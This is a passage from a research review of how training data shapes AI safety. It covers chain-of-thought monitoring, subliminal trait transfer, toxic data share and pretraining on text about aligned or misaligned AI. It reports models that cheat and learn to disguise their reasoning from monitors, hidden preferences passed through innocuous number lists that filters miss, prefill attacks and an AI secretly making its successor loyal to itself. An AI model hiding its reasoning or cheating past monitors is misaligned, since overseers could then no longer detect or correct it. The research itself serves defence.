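Wong and colleagues trained their model to answer without reasoning first. Many models write a long chain of thought before the answer, and developers would like to read it for signs of cheating. Wong and colleagues cite work by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues in which penalising what the chain of thought revealed failed to stop the cheating and led the model to disguise its reasoning. They also cite Drori, Marks and colleagues, who say the same may happen when the monitor sees only the final output.

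Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token answer, and a monitor penalises the answer. GRPO, a policy gradient method, gives all 2,100 tokens the same negative advantage, so the sentence in which the model stated its plan to cheat also becomes less probable. This suggests that the model can stop stating such plans before it stops cheating.

More accurate credit assignment would not solve this. A sentence that makes a penalised answer more likely has earned a negative advantage, however useful it was to someone reading the reasoning. To preserve the evidence, the developer has to withhold credit on purpose:

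A_t = task advantage, for reasoning tokens

A_t = task advantage + penalty advantage, for answer tokens

This stops the penalty from acting directly on the reasoning, but the penalty could still affect it indirectly. The same parameters produce both parts of the response, so a model that learns to write innocent-looking answers may also learn to write innocent-looking reasoning. With this split, reasoning that leads to successful cheating also still receives the full task reward.

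## Harms that no single document contains

Filters, loss masks and penalties all depend on finding the harmful text, but a model can pick up an unwanted trait from data in which every document looks harmless. Some traits also depend mostly on how much of a certain kind of text the data contains. In both cases, the developer has to make decisions about the dataset as a whole.

### A preference passed on through numbers

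In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues used one model, the teacher, to write training data for another, the student. A system prompt told the teacher to love a particular animal, such as owls, and the teacher then continued lists of random numbers. The researchers kept only the answers that consisted entirely of properly formatted numbers and fine-tuned the student on them, without the prompt. The student also began to name owls as its favourite animal.

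Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the original effect was strong and consistent in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but appeared for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They replicated it on Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000 number lists. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate reached 50.4% at the best setting with Qwen's default system prompt, and 97.9% with a ChatGPT prompt in both training and testing. When they trained with the default prompt and tested with no system prompt, the rate never exceeded 13.1%.

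The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and the student start from the same model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation. The prompt about owls shifts the teacher's internal activations in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same weights learns to reproduce those numbers by shifting its own activations the same way, which also makes it favour owls. A different model represents the preference differently, so the same numbers don't push it toward owls. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing the numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared.

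### Why content filters miss it

A content filter judges what a text is about, so it can't flag these lists of numbers, which have no subject. Labeling spans or tokens instead doesn't help. If the owl-loving teacher continues a list with 412 where an ordinary copy of the model would have written 398, nothing about 412 is suspicious, and it would probably do no harm in the training data of an unrelated model. Its effect depends on which model wrote it and which model learns from it, and a label based on the text alone can't capture that.

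Schrodi and colleagues had found that the signal depends on "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) used these tokens to compare units of intervention on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. About 10% of the tokens diverged. Masking selected tokens worked better than dropping whole lists, probably because the signal is spread thinly over many lists. But to find the divergence tokens, the researchers had to compare the teacher with extra teachers trained to prefer other animals. A developer who doesn't know which trait to look for can't make that comparison.

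Data attribution needs no extra teachers, but it still needs questions that bring out the trait. Training Qwen2.5-3B on the 10% of tokens that the best method scored highest taught it a preference for dogs as well as training on the full dataset did. For elephants, the same method separated influential tokens from the rest much less clearly. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent reason why a method worked for some animals and models but not others.

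The developer could instead filter by source and exclude all training data from any model that shares the student's starting weights, unless that model is trustworthy. This requires no search for suspicious tokens, but it discards everything useful that the teacher wrote. It also requires a record of which model wrote each text, which web pages seldom have. None of these studies tests it as a defence. It would block only the hidden route, since a teacher from another family can still produce text that openly states a preference for owls.

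It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Most of the experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added parameters. Nief and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights, and Blank and colleagues also saw it only with low-rank training. Ordinary pretraining updates all the weights, so these results give little reason to expect the effect there. But customer fine-tuning services often use LoRA, and small changes can strengthen the effect as well as weaken it. Llama-3 models showed little of it under the standard recipe, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that adding 16 tokens to the system prompt in both training and testing was enough to produce it. Hadley and Gultepe, in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026),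 made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model by adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student.

### Harmful answers from harmless facts

A model can also combine harmless statements into a harmful answer. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies this using an invented world of drugs and their effects. Text saying that a drug causes heart failure counts as harmless, because patients ask about side effects, but text that starts from heart failure and names a drug to cause it counts as harmful.

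The researchers pretrained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of the data and then taught them to refuse harmful requests. A model pretrained without any harmful statements still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when an attacker wrote the first words of its reply, and 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. It had learned the side effects and could reverse them. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

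Keeping the side effects and inserting a short "safe" or "unsafe" verdict after each stretch of text worked better. The two attack rates were 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy was 75.0%. The attacker's task is easier in the invented world than it often is in reality, because one reversed fact is a complete harmful answer, while building a real weapon takes many steps. Still, no filter can remove the harmful document here, because it isn't in the data. The developer has to either give up the model's knowledge of the subject or change how the model uses that knowledge.

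### How much toxic text to keep

Individual toxic documents are easy to recognise, but their effect on a model depends on their share of the data. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. Their strictest toxicity filter kept 61% of a large web corpus. The model trained on what remained wrote less toxic text, but it was also worse at identifying toxic text, and its question answering scores fell by 2.7%. Removing the *least* toxic 8% of documents instead produced the model that was best at identifying toxic text, and raised question answering scores by 1.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that the loss from the strict filter may partly reflect having less data.

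They suspected that later training could deal with toxic output, so they advised developers to put identification first. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of the one-billion-parameter OLMo model on a fixed amount of clean web text, and varied the share of the data that came from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the direction associated with toxicity as it generates text.

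The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
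| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic after every treatment, though only barely after supervised fine-tuning. Steering at the same strength also reduced the 4chan model's general ability more, so it is fairer to compare results with similar losses of ability. Medium steering reduced the 4chan model's ability slightly less than strong steering reduced the clean model's, and left it less than half as toxic. On a second set of prompts, however, the same comparison shows no advantage for the 4chan model, which had a toxicity score of 14.3 against the clean model's 13.3. On those prompts, training on 4chan text helped only with gentler steering.

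When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean model. Li, Chen and colleagues think a model that sees little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so steering away from toxicity disturbs those concepts too. With more examples, the model represents toxicity along a more distinct direction. No single post makes that difference, so a filter that judges documents one at a time can't find the best amount of toxic text.

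This doesn't contradict the evidence that removing text keeps a model from learning virology or medicine. A model has to recognise an insult to avoid writing one, and SLUNG also improved recognition by keeping toxic sentences in the context. But a model can refuse questions about a laboratory protocol without having learned it, and Rathi and Radford's model refused medical questions more readily after token removal. Anyone with the weights can also switch off the steering that makes the 4chan model less toxic. That may be acceptable for rudeness in a hosted chatbot, whose users don't have the weights, but not for instructions on growing a pathogen.

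### Text about how AI systems behave

A novel about a murderous computer is harmless to read, and so is a research paper on how AI systems might deceive their developers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a large amount of such text teaches a model to behave like the machines it describes. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used a word list to filter out most discussion of AI, along with text about hostile fictional machines, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained two others on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the data and showed AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

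Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. For example, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first group of questions but not those in the second.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
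|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the 51% in the third row doesn't indicate a preference for misaligned actions. The increase also didn't carry over to the other situations. After identical chat training, the model trained on text about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one.

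The good examples still helped after chat training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on the good examples averaged 45% on seven ability tests, down from 49%. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is a simple test, and their models were too weak for realistic tasks in which an AI acts over many steps.

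### Dropping harmful documents or commenting on them

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) compared dropping harmful documents with keeping them and adding comments. Their main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. A classifier flagged 5.5% of those tokens as belonging to harmful documents. For the filtered model, they masked the loss on every token in those documents, which in effect dropped them.

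In the other approach, a language model wrote short first-person reflections that judged a document against a written constitution of values. The researchers inserted one reflection at a random point in every harmful document and in an equal amount of harmless text, about 10% of all documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55% to the training text.

Models trained with reflections resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) better than both the filtered model and an ordinary one. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, the model trained on reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Filtering did not produce this improvement. However, after pretraining, all the models were fine-tuned on answers written in the style of the reflections, which suited the models already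 trained on that style. The gain on the dilemmas appeared only with this fine-tuning.

Minder and colleagues also tested variants of the method on smaller models. When they masked the loss on the harmful documents and trained only on the reflections, the model followed the constitution hardly better than an ordinary one. Putting reflections only in harmful documents, or only in harmless ones, also weakened the result. The value of a reflection therefore depends on what the model learns from the rest of the data, and not only on the harmful document it corrects.

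### When to intervene

Minder and colleagues tested timing by giving one model the reflections only in the last stage of pretraining. It resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the model given them throughout, but it chose the risky option on the dilemmas about 19 points more often. Both models trained on the same tokens, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. In models with 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth of the training text, the gap was only about 4 points.

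Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested when to add Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, adding the interventions from the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. Without the interventions, the models saw only safe text. With ordinary text generation, the models that got the interventions at 20% or 60% were the safest before any fine-tuning, and the model that never got them was the least safe. Steering generation with the warning tags worked best in the model that had the interventions from the start, perhaps because it had longer to learn what the tags meant.

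An earlier start also means more intervention text. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this text did not consistently make the models safer, and they take this as a sign that timing itself matters. But the same pattern would also appear if a moderate amount of text worked best, as it did with 4chan posts.

Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from 500 million tokens of good examples added at the end of pretraining. After chat training, that model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that saw about ten times as many examples throughout pretraining. Late training may be enough for behaviour that the added text demonstrates directly, such as making the right choice in a familiar situation. Starting early mattered more for Minder and colleagues' dilemmas, which were less familiar. A filter meant to keep knowledge out of a model has to act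 before the model learns the material, and Rathi and Radford's filter lost most of its effect when they started it late.

### One training run per data mix

Most of this evidence comes from a single pretraining run for each version of the data. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on high-end chips, too many for them to repeat the runs. Their error bars come from rewording the questions, so they don't show how much a second run would differ. Li, Chen and colleagues trained two models per mix. Longpre and colleagues report that leaving out books, 7% of one corpus, reduced toxic output by an average of 6.2%. Most of that average comes from one bias score, which fell from 4.6 to 4.0, with a margin of error of at least 0.7 on each figure.

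Changing the data mix also changes several other things at once. *Alignment Pretraining* filtered out news, fiction and research about AI together, then repeated other documents to fill the gap. Any of these changes could have contributed to the drop from 45% to 31%. The 4chan posts were informal and argumentative as well as toxic, and they made the training set larger.

Data attribution could in principle identify the documents responsible, but it was unreliable for whole samples even in Weckbecker and colleagues' experiment, where the texts were short lists of numbers and the trait was a favourite animal. It may be more practical to train many copies of one finished model on different subsets of the added documents and compare them, since Tice and colleagues' late addition took one billion tokens of further training, including repeated ordinary text. This would work only for effects that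 late training can produce, which may exclude the change in values that Minder and colleagues saw only with an early start.
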